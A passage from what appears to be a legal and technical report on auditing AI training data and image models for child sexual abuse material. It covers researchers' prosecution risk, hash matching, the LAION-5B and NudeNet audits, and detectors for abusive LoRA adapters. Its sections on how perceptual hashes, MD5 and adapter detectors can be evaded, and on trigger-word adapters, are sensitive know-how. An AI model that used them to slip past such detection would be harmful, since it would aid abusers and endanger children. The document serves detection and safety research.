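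Under the reasoning in *Matthews*, she could not tell a jury why she had kept the images. The prosecution would have to show that she knew what the 30 pictures contained, and her own labels would prove it. She could point out that Matthews traded images, while she shared nothing and did not encourage anyone to produce more. But the court's ruling on motive did not depend on the trading, and the possession offence also uses the word "knowingly". Her research plan and ethics approval would not be a defence, though they might persuade a prosecutor not to charge her or a judge to be lenient.

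She would do better in England if prosecutors charged her only with possession. Her records would help prove that the research was genuine, which neither Matthews nor Atkins managed to do. It would be harder to prove that she had no alternative, because a prosecutor could ask why a hotline or the police had not labelled the images for her. Since she opened all 40 files, prosecutors could also charge her with making the 30 illegal images, which would put her in the same position as Bagley.

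Under *Boland*, she could be sued in the United States even if nobody prosecuted her. If the 30 images showed 30 different children, and all of them were identified and won their suits, the statutory minimum damages would total $4.5 million. She could argue that she had created nothing and that a private copy injured nobody. The Sixth Circuit was unsympathetic to a similar argument, remarking that, by Boland's reasoning, a collector who never shared his images would cause no harm.

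### How likely is a prosecution?

These cases show that the law allows prosecutors to charge people who test AI systems in good faith, but they are weaker evidence that prosecutors would want to. None of the defendants was testing an AI system, and each had a weakness that a careful auditor could avoid: Matthews traded images, Atkins's account was implausible, and Boland ignored a judge's instruction.

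Some would argue that prosecutors' discretion is therefore enough protection. In England these charges need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the Crown Prosecution Service, although an ordinary Crown prosecutor can give it. Judges have also criticised trivial cases. Goodland, whose appeal the court heard with Atkins's, had only taped together parts of two lawful photographs. According to the law firm Swan Turton, the court urged the Director to take more care before consenting to such "pitiful" prosecutions.

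Discretion also avoids giving offenders a written exemption to exploit. When Congress considered a defence for works of serious value in 1983, the Justice Department warned that it could become an "appealing loophole". A postal inspector testified that investigators had found teachers, psychologists and journalists among the collectors. More recently, a court jailed a former Oxford philosophy lecturer who had written about the ethics of child pornography. The Independent's *Former Oxford University lecturer who wrote about ‘ethics of child pornography’ jailed* reported that police had found 2,992 indecent images in his possession.

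But the Justice Department also told Congress in 1983 that the defence was unnecessary, because a defendant could still argue that the law was unconstitutional as applied to his case. When Matthews tried a version of that argument, federal prosecutors persuaded the judge to keep it from the jury. The department now has a published policy of not charging good-faith security researchers, but it covers computer hacking, not CSAM.

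In England, an agreement between the Crown Prosecution Service and the police recognises that people who find illegal images by accident need protection if they copy them to make a report. It also says that anyone who seeks out such material without a "legitimate duty" to do so "will be liable to prosecution". An auditor looks for the material on purpose, and it is unclear whether a research contract would count as a legitimate duty.

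English prosecutors have also charged people whose motives they did not question. In *William & Ors v R* (2021), a Court of Appeal case, a woman received an abuse video from her partner and forwarded it to 17 people, including her sister, a senior police officer. In her message, she called the video "so sad" and said she hoped the person responsible would get life in prison. The prosecution did not allege any sexual interest or sinister purpose. The jury still rejected her claim that she had a legitimate reason and convicted her of distributing the video. It also convicted her sister of possessing it, and both received community orders with unpaid work.

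The risk of prosecution is therefore real, though probably low for an auditor who shares no images and works under a university's supervision.

### Deterrence without a prosecution

An investigation can do serious damage even if it never leads to a charge. Police raided the home and office of Bill Thompson, a criminologist at Reading University and an expert witness in child abuse cases, and took his computers, teaching materials and case files. The university suspended him for a year before the police said they would not charge him, according to Times Higher Education's *Child-abuse expert to sue police after raid on home* (2003). Thompson complained that academics could use the legal protection for research only after a prosecution had begun, and that this was preventing important work.

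Universities and companies may stop an audit long before the police get involved. An ethics board has to consider whether a study is lawful even if prosecution is unlikely, and it cannot easily approve one whose legality a jury would decide afterwards. Insurance policies commonly exclude deliberate criminal acts, so a researcher might have to pay for her own lawyer. She also cannot assume that her employer will support her. After Bagley's conviction, Southampton University said it had never known of any research requiring illegal images and did not condone illegal activity.

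## Can training data be checked by hashes alone?

Hashes let an auditor find copies of known abuse images in a dataset without looking at any of them, and in some cases without downloading them. But hashes cannot identify images that no hotline has assessed, and someone who is legally allowed to view the images still has to confirm the matches.

### How a computer matches images

To check a dataset against a hotline's hash list, an auditor calculates a code, or hash, for each image and looks for it on the list. If she downloads the dataset to do this, she may end up with illegal images on her own computer.

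Cryptographic hashes identify exact copies. NCMEC uses two of them, MD5 and SHA-1, according to *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of what companies disclose about child sexual exploitation. MD5 turns a file of any size into a code of 128 ones and zeros. Changing a single pixel changes the code completely, so the auditor looks only for identical codes. If she compared five billion images with a list of 16 million MD5 codes, the chance that even one would match a different image's code by accident would be less than one in a billion billion.

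But websites often shrink or compress uploaded pictures, and each new version has a different cryptographic hash. Perceptual hashes can match these altered copies because they are based on what the picture looks like. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* gives a simplified example, in which the computer divides a picture into parts and records a one or a zero for each, depending on whether that part is lighter or darker than average. A smaller copy has the same pattern of light and dark, so its perceptual hash is almost the same.

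Real systems are more elaborate. Meta has published a perceptual hash called PDQ for anyone to use. Documentation on pkg.go.dev, a directory of open-source code, lists its steps:

1. Shrink the image to at most 512 by 512 pixels and convert it to shades of grey.
2. Smooth it and shrink it again, to 64 by 64.
3. Break the result down into wave-like patterns of light and dark, and keep the strengths of 256 of the broadest patterns.
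4. Record a one for each pattern that is stronger than the median and a zero for each of the others, which gives a code of 256 digits.

The computer compares two images by counting the places where their codes differ. This count is called the distance, and the recommended rule for PDQ is to treat a distance of 31 or less as a match. Two codes made of random digits would differ in about 128 places, far more than 31, but real pictures are not random, and innocent images with a similar layout can have similar codes. PDQ therefore also produces a quality score, which is low for images too plain to give a reliable code.

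Raising the distance threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent images. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, studied this trade-off for PDQ and other popular hashes by measuring the distances between unrelated images, and between each of a million images and seven altered versions of it. Where these distances overlap, any threshold will miss some altered copies or flag some unrelated images.

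### Who compiles the lists and who may use them

Hotlines compile the main hash lists. NCMEC analysts review an image at least three times before adding its hash, and by the end of 2025 NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity that runs Canada's hotline, has its own list and offers a free matching service, Shield, to website administrators and hosting companies, according to Project Arachnid's *A world leader in reducing the availability of child sexual abuse material*.

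An independent auditor usually belongs to none of these groups and has to ask a hotline or a company for access, which some have granted.

Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the most widely used perceptual hash for CSAM. Neither its full workings nor NCMEC's database is public, because offenders could use them to get around the checks. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a review of automated content analysis, points out that this secrecy also prevents independent audits. An auditor who uses PhotoDNA therefore has to rely on error rates reported by others.

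### The Stanford audit of LAION-5B

LAION-5B is an index of about 5.85 billion images on the public web, which the nonprofit LAION compiled for training AI models. It contains links and captions but no images, so anyone training a model on it must download the images from the original websites. LAION had tried to filter out illegal content, but its lead engineer acknowledged in 2021 that some might remain, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). Someone reported a suspicious entry in August 2022 and got no response for seven months.

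In September 2023, after an outside tip, the Stanford Internet Observatory began a systematic search. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several kinds of matching. Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, interviewed Thiel about how these methods worked together.

1. Thiel selected the images most likely to be illegal, mainly by using scores for explicit content that LAION's own software had given them. He could not check everything, because Microsoft's PhotoDNA service accepted about five links a second by default. At that speed the whole dataset would have taken 37 years.
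2. He sent the links to Microsoft, whose computers fetched each image and compared its hash with those of known CSAM. Stanford's computers downloaded nothing at this stage.
3. He passed the matching links to C3P, whose analysts are allowed to view such images. They picked out false matches and cases where they could not judge the person's age.
4. He used the confirmed matches to find similar entries elsewhere in the dataset, which gave him hundreds of thousands more links to send to Microsoft.
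5. He ran images that PhotoDNA did not recognise through a classifier made by Thorn, which estimates how likely an unfamiliar image is to be CSAM. He sent the links with the highest scores to C3P.
6. He compared cryptographic hashes from the dataset's records with a list that NCMEC provided.

PhotoDNA found only 27 matches in the first segment of the dataset, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. By the end of the search, Thiel had 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them, 404 Media reported. C3P could not check images that were no longer online, so the other 2,218 were not necessarily false alarms.

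The researchers did not view any abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. But in the fifth step, they did more than send links to other people. They set up a temporary cloud system to run a classifier, which has to process the image itself. Since PhotoDNA had not recognised those images, Stanford could say that it did not knowingly possess CSAM. But the step was meant to find CSAM, so a cautious auditor might prefer to have a hotline run the classifier.

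Thiel considered the total a significant undercount. About 30% of the links he checked were dead, but a developer who had downloaded the dataset earlier could have trained a model on the missing images. The hash lists were also incomplete, and LAION's scores for explicit content were not very accurate. He told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

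### What happened to the dataset

LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist that same day, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, since security researchers usually give an organisation time to fix a fault before they announce it. But even with an earlier warning, LAION could not have recalled the copies that other people already had.

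Removing the links safely was also difficult. Publishing a list of them would have given offenders a directory of abuse images. Even releasing a corrected dataset would have been risky, because anyone with the old version could compare the two to find the deleted links. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other links at the same time, so that the dangerous ones were a tiny fraction of the deletions.

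To find links to suspected child sexual abuse material, LAION used cryptographic hashes that it had calculated in early 2023 to detect tampering with the dataset. It compared these with lists from C3P, the IWF and Thiel, so its staff never had to open a suspicious link, and dead links could be checked too. LAION removed the 2,236 links that matched the lists and, in August 2024, released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries.

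| Source of the list | Hashes provided | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to more than 2,236 because the lists overlapped. LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound on the links to CSAM known to the two hotlines, and says that it refutes claims of "many thousands". The figure cannot refute those claims, because the search looked mostly for exact copies of listed images and could have missed resized copies and unreported images.

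In LAION's own check, the two hotlines' lists produced at most 1,147 of the matches, so at least 1,089 came only from Thiel's much shorter list. An auditor with only the hotlines' lists would have missed nearly half of the links that LAION removed, and one with only the IWF's list would have found fewer than one in 100. The hotlines probably lacked the exact codes of altered copies that Thiel had found by perceptual matching.

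ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised the cleaned dataset but wanted developers to withdraw the "tainted models" already trained on the old one. Runway ML took down an older image generator around the time of the re-release. Thiel said nobody was quite sure of the legal position of researchers who still have the original images. Re-LAION-5B at least lets them identify the removed entries and delete them without opening any.

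### NudeNet and Amazon

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) has since found a much higher proportion of abuse images in NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 pictures that researchers use to train software to detect nudity. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that C3P knew or suspected to be child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or other harmful material involving minors. More than 120 showed known or identified victims. The total is about one image in 1,000, whereas LAION removed about one link in 2.6 million. The figures are not strictly comparable, because C3P staff looked at images directly and counted some that might not meet the legal definition of CSAM.

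NudeNet had been available to download since June 2019. C3P identified more than 250 academic works that had cited or used it, or had used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 works C3P examined more closely, 13 had used the dataset itself. Those researchers may have stored CSAM for years without knowing it, but anyone who has read C3P's findings and still keeps a copy will find it harder to claim they didn't know.

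Amazon also used hash comparison to scan its training data in 2025, and the scan produced about 250 false alarms for every real image. The company used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation. Amazon removed every flagged file before training.

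NCMEC complained mainly that it could do nothing with the reports. They contained almost no information about where the images came from, who had shared them or whether they were still online. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports did not include the file or its hash. It therefore could not check the matches, ask a website to remove the images or help the police find a child. It also said it learned of the false alarms only in January 2026, after the year's reports were in.

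Amazon replied that it had obtained the data from external sources and did not have these details. It said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would not be actionable, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. But after people reviewed the flagged files, Amazon gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed images, so it could provide at least some of the missing details. NCMEC says that Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026. An auditor can avoid this problem by recording each image's web address and hash before deleting anything.

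Other developers also scan their training data. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg they had found and reported suspected CSAM, and Anthropic said it had scanned its data but had not reported any. An NCMEC official said in January 2026 that companies other than Amazon had sent only "a handful of reports", although NCMEC later counted more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data, not including Amazon's. Outsiders cannot repeat any of these scans because the data is private. Thiel could audit LAION-5B only because LAION had published it.

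### A worked example with five billion images

The usefulness of a scan depends heavily on how often innocent images match the list. Suppose an auditor scans five billion images and can obtain all of them. The remaining inputs are also assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

- 10,000 of the images are CSAM
- half of those are on the hash list
- the scan recognises 95% of the listed images, including altered copies
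- one innocent image in a million matches the list by mistake.

The scan would find 4,750 known images and miss 250. It would also miss all 5,000 images that are not on the list, so it would find slightly less than half of the CSAM. About 5,000 innocent images would match by mistake, so roughly half of the 9,750 flagged files would be false alarms. The next table shows the effect of changing only the rate of false matches.

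| Innocent images that match by mistake | False matches | Share of flagged files that are CSAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 50 | 99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 5,000 | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 4,600 | 1.1 million | 0.4% |

The last row is similar to Amazon's experience. Amazon says only that it scanned "billions" of files, but if it had scanned five billion, its false-match rate would have been about one in 4,600. The table simplifies the choice of threshold, since a stricter one would produce fewer false matches but miss more altered copies.

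Someone has to check the flagged files, and an independent auditor needs help to do it. If a hotline analyst spent one minute on each file, 9,750 files would take about four working weeks. At the rate in the last row, one analyst would need about ten years. A hotline might reasonably refuse, because the same staff also look for children who are being abused now. The auditor could send a random sample instead, which would be enough to estimate the total but would leave most of the images unconfirmed.

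If the dataset contained only links and 30% of them no longer worked, as in Thiel's audit, the scan would find about 3,325 known images instead of 4,750. Cryptographic hashes calculated before the links died could identify some of the rest, but only exact copies of listed images.

### Images that are not on any list

A hash list covers only images that someone has already found and judged illegal. This limit matters more as AI-generated CSAM spreads, because a generator can produce new images faster than analysts can assess them. Even C3P, which has one of the largest lists, did not search NudeNet for abuse images it had not seen before.

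Classifiers can look for unfamiliar images, but they are hard to test. A fair test would need a large collection of real CSAM, which most researchers may not legally hold. *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2020) found that earlier studies had either used unrealistic images or relied on the authorities to test their classifiers on small datasets that did not represent what is on the internet. Kale and colleagues confirm that such tests still have no standard dataset.

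Even a classifier that wrongly flagged only one innocent image in 1,000 would flag five million innocent images in a dataset of five billion. Classifiers are therefore more useful for deciding which images a hotline should look at first, as in Thiel's audit, than for counting how many are illegal.

Auditors can also search the text around an image. *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes classifiers that use information such as file names and locations and never process the images. This avoids the legal problem of holding the images, but a description is weak evidence of what a picture shows. The suspicious entries that prompted Stanford's investigation produced no PhotoDNA matches.

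### Weaknesses in the hashes

Different files almost never share a cryptographic hash by accident, but with older types of hash, someone can create a match deliberately. NCMEC told Congress in 2023 that "images that share the same MD5 hash are identical", as *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* records. This is a safe assumption for ordinary web images, but not if someone is trying to mislead the scan, because researchers have known for years how to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash.

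Perceptual hashes are easier to attack. Researchers have shown that someone can alter an image so that PhotoDNA or PDQ no longer recognises it, or make an innocent image match a listed one. The second attack could be used to frame someone, which is another reason for a person to check each match before anyone makes an accusation. The danger is probably smaller for an audit of web data than for a messaging service, since most of the pictures were not posted with the audit in mind.

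Researchers have partly reversed PhotoDNA's perceptual hashes to recreate very small thumbnails of the original images. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* suggests that the hashes might therefore count as encoded CSAM, which would make them illegal to possess. This relies on US legal wording about data that can be converted into an image, which might also cover a model's weights. The argument remains speculative, and companies hold lists of these hashes with NCMEC's approval.

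Auditors can reduce this risk by sending links to a matching service such as Microsoft's, so that they never receive the perceptual hashes. If they need their own list, they can ask for cryptographic hashes, which do not contain enough information to reconstruct a picture.

### Verifying a secret list

Anyone who uses a hash list has to trust the people who compiled it. An outsider cannot tell whether an entry is a mistake, or whether a government has arranged for someone to add lawful images that it wants to suppress. In 2023 Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, then at Princeton University, proposed a partial solution in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*. They had in mind services that check users' encrypted content against a secret list, and designed cryptographic methods that would give the public three kinds of assurance:

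- Independent groups, such as child-safety organisations in different countries, can certify the list. Anyone can then verify that the service is using the list they approved, without seeing what is on it.
- The service can prove that a particular lawful image is not on the list, again without revealing the other entries.
- Users whose content produced a false match eventually find out about it.

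The first method would make it harder for a company or government to change the list in secret. But it cannot prove that every entry is illegal, because the public still has to trust the groups that certified the list. The second works for one image at a time, so it would miss a wrongly listed image that nobody asks about. None of the methods can show that the list is complete.

For audits of training data, a certified list would help outsiders confirm which list a developer had used. They would still need evidence that the developer had checked all of the data against it and acted on the matches.

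### Hash lists of whole models

A model is also a file, so it has a cryptographic hash. If a hotline or police force concluded that a LoRA adapter was built to produce CSAM, it could share the adapter's hash with sites that host models. The sites could then block new uploads of the same file without running it. If a site publishes the hashes of its files, an auditor could also check for a known adapter there without downloading it, and so without possessing a file that may itself be illegal.

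Such a list can catch only exact copies. People routinely modify models and share the results, and each modified file has a new hash. Perceptual hashing compares how pictures look, so it does not solve this, and no equally well-established method exists for recognising a slightly altered model. Someone also has to identify the first copy as abusive before it can be listed, and matching hashes cannot show what an unlisted model can produce.

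## Can a model's capacity be tested without producing illegal images?

Auditors can partly test a model's capacity without producing illegal images. They can use harmless stand-ins to test whether the model combines things it learned separately, or examine its internals for signs that someone has specialised it for abuse imagery. But researchers do not yet know how well results with stand-ins carry over to real child sexual abuse material, and the internal tests have so far worked only on LoRA adapters.

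### Why ordinary red teaming fails

Ordinary red teaming relies on inspecting what a model produces. *FVH-Bench* (2026), for example, gave the same prompts to 11 current generators, recorded how often each one refused, and scored the resulting images. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) also had people check a sample of the images, because automatic moderation tools make mistakes.

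With CSAM, each of these steps can be a crime, so a larger and more informative test would only mean more offences.

Another weakness of prompting, even on lawful subjects, is that it shows only how the model responded to the prompts someone tried. A model that refused a thousand requests may comply with the next one.

Few developers publish any test for CSAM. Kale and colleagues checked the public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators. Nine had a model card or system card, a document that describes a model and how it was tested. Only two of these cards mentioned evaluations for CSAM, and both were for versions of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Other developers may run tests without publishing them, so the count doesn't measure how safe the models are.

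### Testing with eyeglasses

A proxy test uses lawful material in place of illegal material. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) used one to examine a common recommendation from child-safety groups, which advise developers to remove pictures of children from training data that includes adult sexual content so that the model cannot combine the two. The researchers tested whether removing pictures of children would stop a model from generating a child wearing glasses. They chose glasses because, like nudity, they can affect how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child.

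They first found that software cannot reliably remove all pictures of children. The best of more than 20 automated methods detected about 94% of the pictures that showed a child, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of those that did not. In a dataset of billions of images, the 6% it missed would amount to millions of pictures.

The researchers then trained image models from scratch, with and without filtering, on datasets of 2.3 million and 34.3 million images. Paid raters judged whether the generated images showed a child wearing glasses. To measure how hard the filter made it to produce such an image, the researchers calculated how many images someone would have to request for a 95% chance of getting at least one. If each request succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

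With the filtered models, it took 12 requests on the smaller dataset and nine on the larger one. When a program refined the prompts automatically, the numbers fell to nine and seven. Twelve requests correspond to a success rate of a little over one in five, so many requests still succeeded despite the filter. Filtering did raise the average apparent age of the children from seven or eight to about 15, but a 15-year-old is still legally a child.

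Further training on ordinary pictures of children almost cancelled the filter's effect. On the smaller dataset, it then took only one more request than without filtering, and on the larger it took no more. Anyone who downloads an open model can do this training.

Even a perfect filter would not have solved this problem. Creţu and colleagues simulated one by testing an existing model on a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained, so the model could not have seen it. They could not produce the character by prompting. After they trained the model on 200 pictures of the character, 87 of 100 generated images showed it wearing glasses. They concluded that filtering images of children out of training data gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones.

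The models in this study were much smaller than commercial ones, but the researchers expect larger models to combine concepts more easily. A more important limitation is that the filter probably missed some pictures of children wearing glasses. The main experiment therefore shows that the filter failed, but not how much the models relied on combining separate concepts.

### How many examples a model needs

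Kale and colleagues' experiment on hair colour and eyeglasses addresses that question directly, because the training data contained no examples of people with both a certain hair colour and glasses. They trained each small model on 4,000 photographs of celebrities with that hair colour and no glasses, along with a varying number of photographs of people with glasses and a different hair colour.

For blonde hair, the ability appeared suddenly. A model trained on 750 pictures of people in glasses produced a blonde person in glasses about 0.1% of the time. With 1,000 pictures, the rate was 1.5%.

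Those figures measure propensity, meaning what a model tends to produce without special effort. The researchers also measured capability, meaning what someone can make it produce, by steering the model towards the combination. They used black hair for this test. With only 64 pictures of people in glasses, the model produced the combination 9% of the time, and with 250 pictures, 27% of the time.

At a rate of 0.1%, an auditor would need about 3,000 images for a 95% chance of seeing the combination at least once, compared with ten images at 27%. At the lower rate, the auditor might well stop early and call the model safe. The two rates are not strictly comparable because the hair colours differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Offenders are willing to make an effort, so a test of propensity alone would understate the danger.

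Kale and colleagues think the sharp threshold means that partially cleaning training data could work, but only if developers removed nearly all the pictures of children. The filter that Creţu and colleagues used left an estimated 9,800 such pictures in the smaller dataset and 519,000 in the larger, far more than the few hundred that were enough here. How the threshold changes with the size of the model is not known.

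### Gaussian probing

A non-generative test examines a model's internals without producing an output. Researchers from MIT, Boston University and Thorn developed one called Gaussian probing to detect LoRA adapters trained on CSAM (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation without Generation*).

Most image generators start with random noise and turn it into a picture over a series of steps. At each step, the noise passes through many layers of the network, and the numbers that each layer computes are called activations. An adapter changes these activations, and the test looks for the pattern of change typical of abuse imagery:

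1. Load the adapter into the model it was made for.
2. Feed in random noise, drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), without any prompt.
3. Record the activations in a few chosen layers over 30 steps, without converting anything into a picture.
4. Average the recordings over the steps and over many samples of noise. This gives one list of numbers that describes the adapter.
5. Train a simple classifier on the lists for adapters whose purpose is already known, then use it on unknown ones.

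"We never run the model all the way to the end," Suriyakumar says in WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. The stopping point could matter under the US rule on data that can be converted into an image, because the noise becomes more like a picture with each step. An auditor who kept only the averages would probably face less legal risk.

The researchers compared their method, Gaussian probing, with a classifier that used the adapter's weights directly. On adapters from a public hosting site, the two were equally good at telling adapters for adult sexual content from harmless ones. But the weight-based classifier relied partly on the size of the changes an adapter made to the model, which tended to be larger for adult adapters as a side effect of training. The researchers then removed this difference without changing what the adapters did. On a scale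 where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the weight-based classifier's score fell from 0.92 to 0.83, while Gaussian probing's rose from 0.92 to 0.94.

### What the 100% result means

The method found every CSAM adapter in the test, which WebWire reported as "100 percent accuracy", but it also flagged some other adapters by mistake. These errors were most common for the largest of the three image models, where it flagged 4.21% of harmless adapters and 1.90% of adult ones. Some of the flags on adult adapters may have been correct, since the adapters' makers could have used CSAM in training.

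The test included only 126 CSAM adapters, and a method can score perfectly on a small sample even if its true detection rate is well below 100%. For example, a method that detects 85% of such adapters would find all 18 in a sample of 18 about one time in 20. The last column of the table gives the true detection rate at which a perfect score would occur about one time in 20, a common way of setting a lower limit.

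| Model the adapters were made for | CSAM adapters tested | Found | Lower limit for the true detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 18 | 18 | 85% |
| Middle | 34 | 34 | 92% |
| Largest | 74 | 74 | 96% |
| All three together | 126 | 126 | 98% |

On this result, the method probably misses fewer than one in six CSAM adapters for the smallest model and fewer than one in 25 for the largest. The combined figure also assumes that the method works equally well on all three models.

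Even these limits hold only if the tested adapters were a random sample of those that offenders use. Those adapters came from organisations that already had them, so ones that are harder to find may be missing. The harmless and adult adapters came from a public hosting site, so the classifier might have learned to recognise a difference between the sources that is unrelated to abuse. In a separate test with lawful material, Gaussian probing responded mainly to content for two of the models, but to a mixture of content and source for the third. The researchers present the CSAM result as evidence that the groups can be told apart, and do not claim near-perfect detection in practice.

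False alarms would be a bigger problem on a real hosting site, where CSAM adapters are presumably rare. Suppose a site screens 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are CSAM adapters, and the test finds all 100. With a false-alarm rate of 4.21%, it would also flag about 4,200 others, so only one flagged adapter in 43 would be a CSAM adapter. With a rate of 1%, one in 11 would be. Flagged adapters would therefore need a closer check, and the obvious way to check one is to run it and see what it makes, which is illegal for almost everyone.

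### Reading an adapter's weights

In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), Africa, Heine and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute did not run the model at all. They first looked at what hosting sites can learn from adapters' descriptions. Of 63,288 adapters on one large site, only 21% had detailed training records, and uploaders can falsify descriptions.

Their test uses the numbers that make up the adapter. An adapter adds a matrix, Δ*W*, to each model layer it modifies. In the simplest case, Δ*W* = γ*wa*ᵀ, where *a* is the cue that triggers the adapter, *w* is the direction in which it pushes the layer's output, and γ is the strength of the push. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, recovers *w* whatever the value of γ. The researchers do this for each layer, join the results, and train a simple classifier on them. The whole process can run on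 an ordinary processor.

They used age as a proxy for CSAM. They trained 300 adapters on artificial faces of children, youths and adults, and tested whether the classifier could tell which age group each adapter had been trained on. On the same scale as before, it scored 0.993, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. On a broader set of 957 adapters covering seven kinds of subject, Gaussian probing scored slightly higher, at 0.986 against 0.976. Combining the two methods gave scores of up to 0.995, so a hosting site would benefit from using both.

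When the researchers applied the age classifier to 627 adapters with unrelated subjects, such as birds and landscapes, it never confidently assigned one to an age group. By the same reasoning as in the table, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 0.5%. The researchers also made 60 adapters whose learned age appeared only when the prompt contained a secret trigger word. The classifier's overall score fell to 0.83 on these adapters, but its score for children, the group that matters most, was 0.96.

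The classifier's main weakness is that it recognises children, not abuse, so it would presumably also flag an adapter made for family portraits. A site could add a second classifier for sexual content, but Africa and colleagues did not test whether their method can detect an adapter that combines children and sexual content.

### Do results with stand-ins transfer?

Mai and colleagues argue that a proxy might mislead because a model may represent the real material differently from the proxy, and because offenders may customise models in ways that the proxy does not reproduce. Researchers could then overstate how well a detector works or miss cases where it fails.

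A proxy test of a model's capacity can also make a well-protected model look dangerous. Developers may train a model to refuse sexual requests or remove sexual images from its training data, but neither measure would affect a request for eyeglasses. The test can make a dangerous model look safe, too, if offenders try harder than the tester did. Nobody can say which error is more common without comparing proxy results with results from real tests.

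Gaussian probing does not settle the question because the researchers who tested it on real CSAM adapters also used such adapters to train its classifier. The weight-based method's developers trained it entirely on lawful material but never tested it on CSAM adapters. The missing experiment is to build a detector from lawful material alone and have an authorised body test it on CSAM adapters, which Mai and colleagues suggest doing under the UK's new defence for authorised testers.

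### Full models, closed models and evasion

Both internal tests need a collection of labelled adapters made for the same model. No comparable collection of full models exists, and Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether their approach could work on full models.

The adapter tests check for signs that someone trained a file on particular content. The eyeglasses experiments suggest that a general-purpose model may be able to produce CSAM even if nobody trained it to, and a test for specialised training could miss that ability. Such a test could also miss harmless-looking components that produce abuse imagery only when used together.

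Outsiders cannot run either test on a closed model because they cannot see its weights or activations. The company could run the tests itself or give an auditor access. Otherwise, the auditor can only send prompts about lawful subjects. Closed services also filter prompts and finished images, and testing the model's internals does not test those filters. Requests for adult nudity may show whether the general filters work, but not whether the service would block a sexual image of a child.

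It is also uncertain how well the adapter tests would work against a determined offender. Suriyakumar and colleagues tried one kind of manipulation and say that others need study. They ask anyone who finds a weakness to tell them privately before publishing it. The weight-based method withstood several simple alterations, but Africa and colleagues found two other techniques that were moderately effective against it and withheld the details. This caution is sensible, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge how long either test would stay useful once offenders knew sites were using it.

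### Do auditors still need an exemption?

The new methods greatly weaken the case for letting auditors in general produce CSAM, but a case remains for letting a few authorised bodies do so.

The researchers' validation of Gaussian probing supports the view that an exemption is unnecessary. They say they never possessed CSAM or the adapters made to produce it, and that the adapters stayed with "authorized entities" throughout. A hosting site could now screen uploads without generating anything, and it can remove a suspicious file without proving a crime. Researchers can study how models combine concepts by testing harmless ones, such as eyeglasses. None of this creates new abuse images or exposes reviewers to them, whereas every test under an exemption might do both.

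The opposing view is that these methods still depend on someone with access to the real material. Gaussian probing needed real CSAM adapters for training, and the weight-based test needs them for validation. The researchers do not say who held the adapters or how anyone verified what they were, so another team cannot easily repeat the work. Three of the researchers, Portnoff, Simpson and Wang of Thorn, also worked with Kale and colleagues on a paper in which they still call for a secure way for vetted institutions to evaluate models for CSAM.

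The need for legal protection is greatest for auditors of full models and closed services, where no lawful test shows directly whether the safeguards against CSAM work. For adapters, a few bodies could check the detectors against real material, and many others could then use those detectors without handling any of it.

Some of that checking would need legal protection even if nobody generated an image, because possessing such an adapter will be an offence in England and Wales once section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act is in force.

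## How do the limits differ for weapons, classified and terrorist material?

Most laws on weapons and terrorist information depend on what a person intends or who receives the information, while the CSAM offences generally apply whatever the purpose. In the United States, an auditor acting in good faith can usually ask a model about weapons without committing a crime. Her legal risk grows if she shows the answer to a foreign colleague, publishes it, or asks an expert whether it is right. In the UK, viewing or saving an answer that would help a terrorist can be an offence, but the law accepts academic research as an excuse.

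### Nuclear information that may be secret from the start

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects a category of information called Restricted Data. The Energy Department's rules, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018), define it as all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material, or using that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

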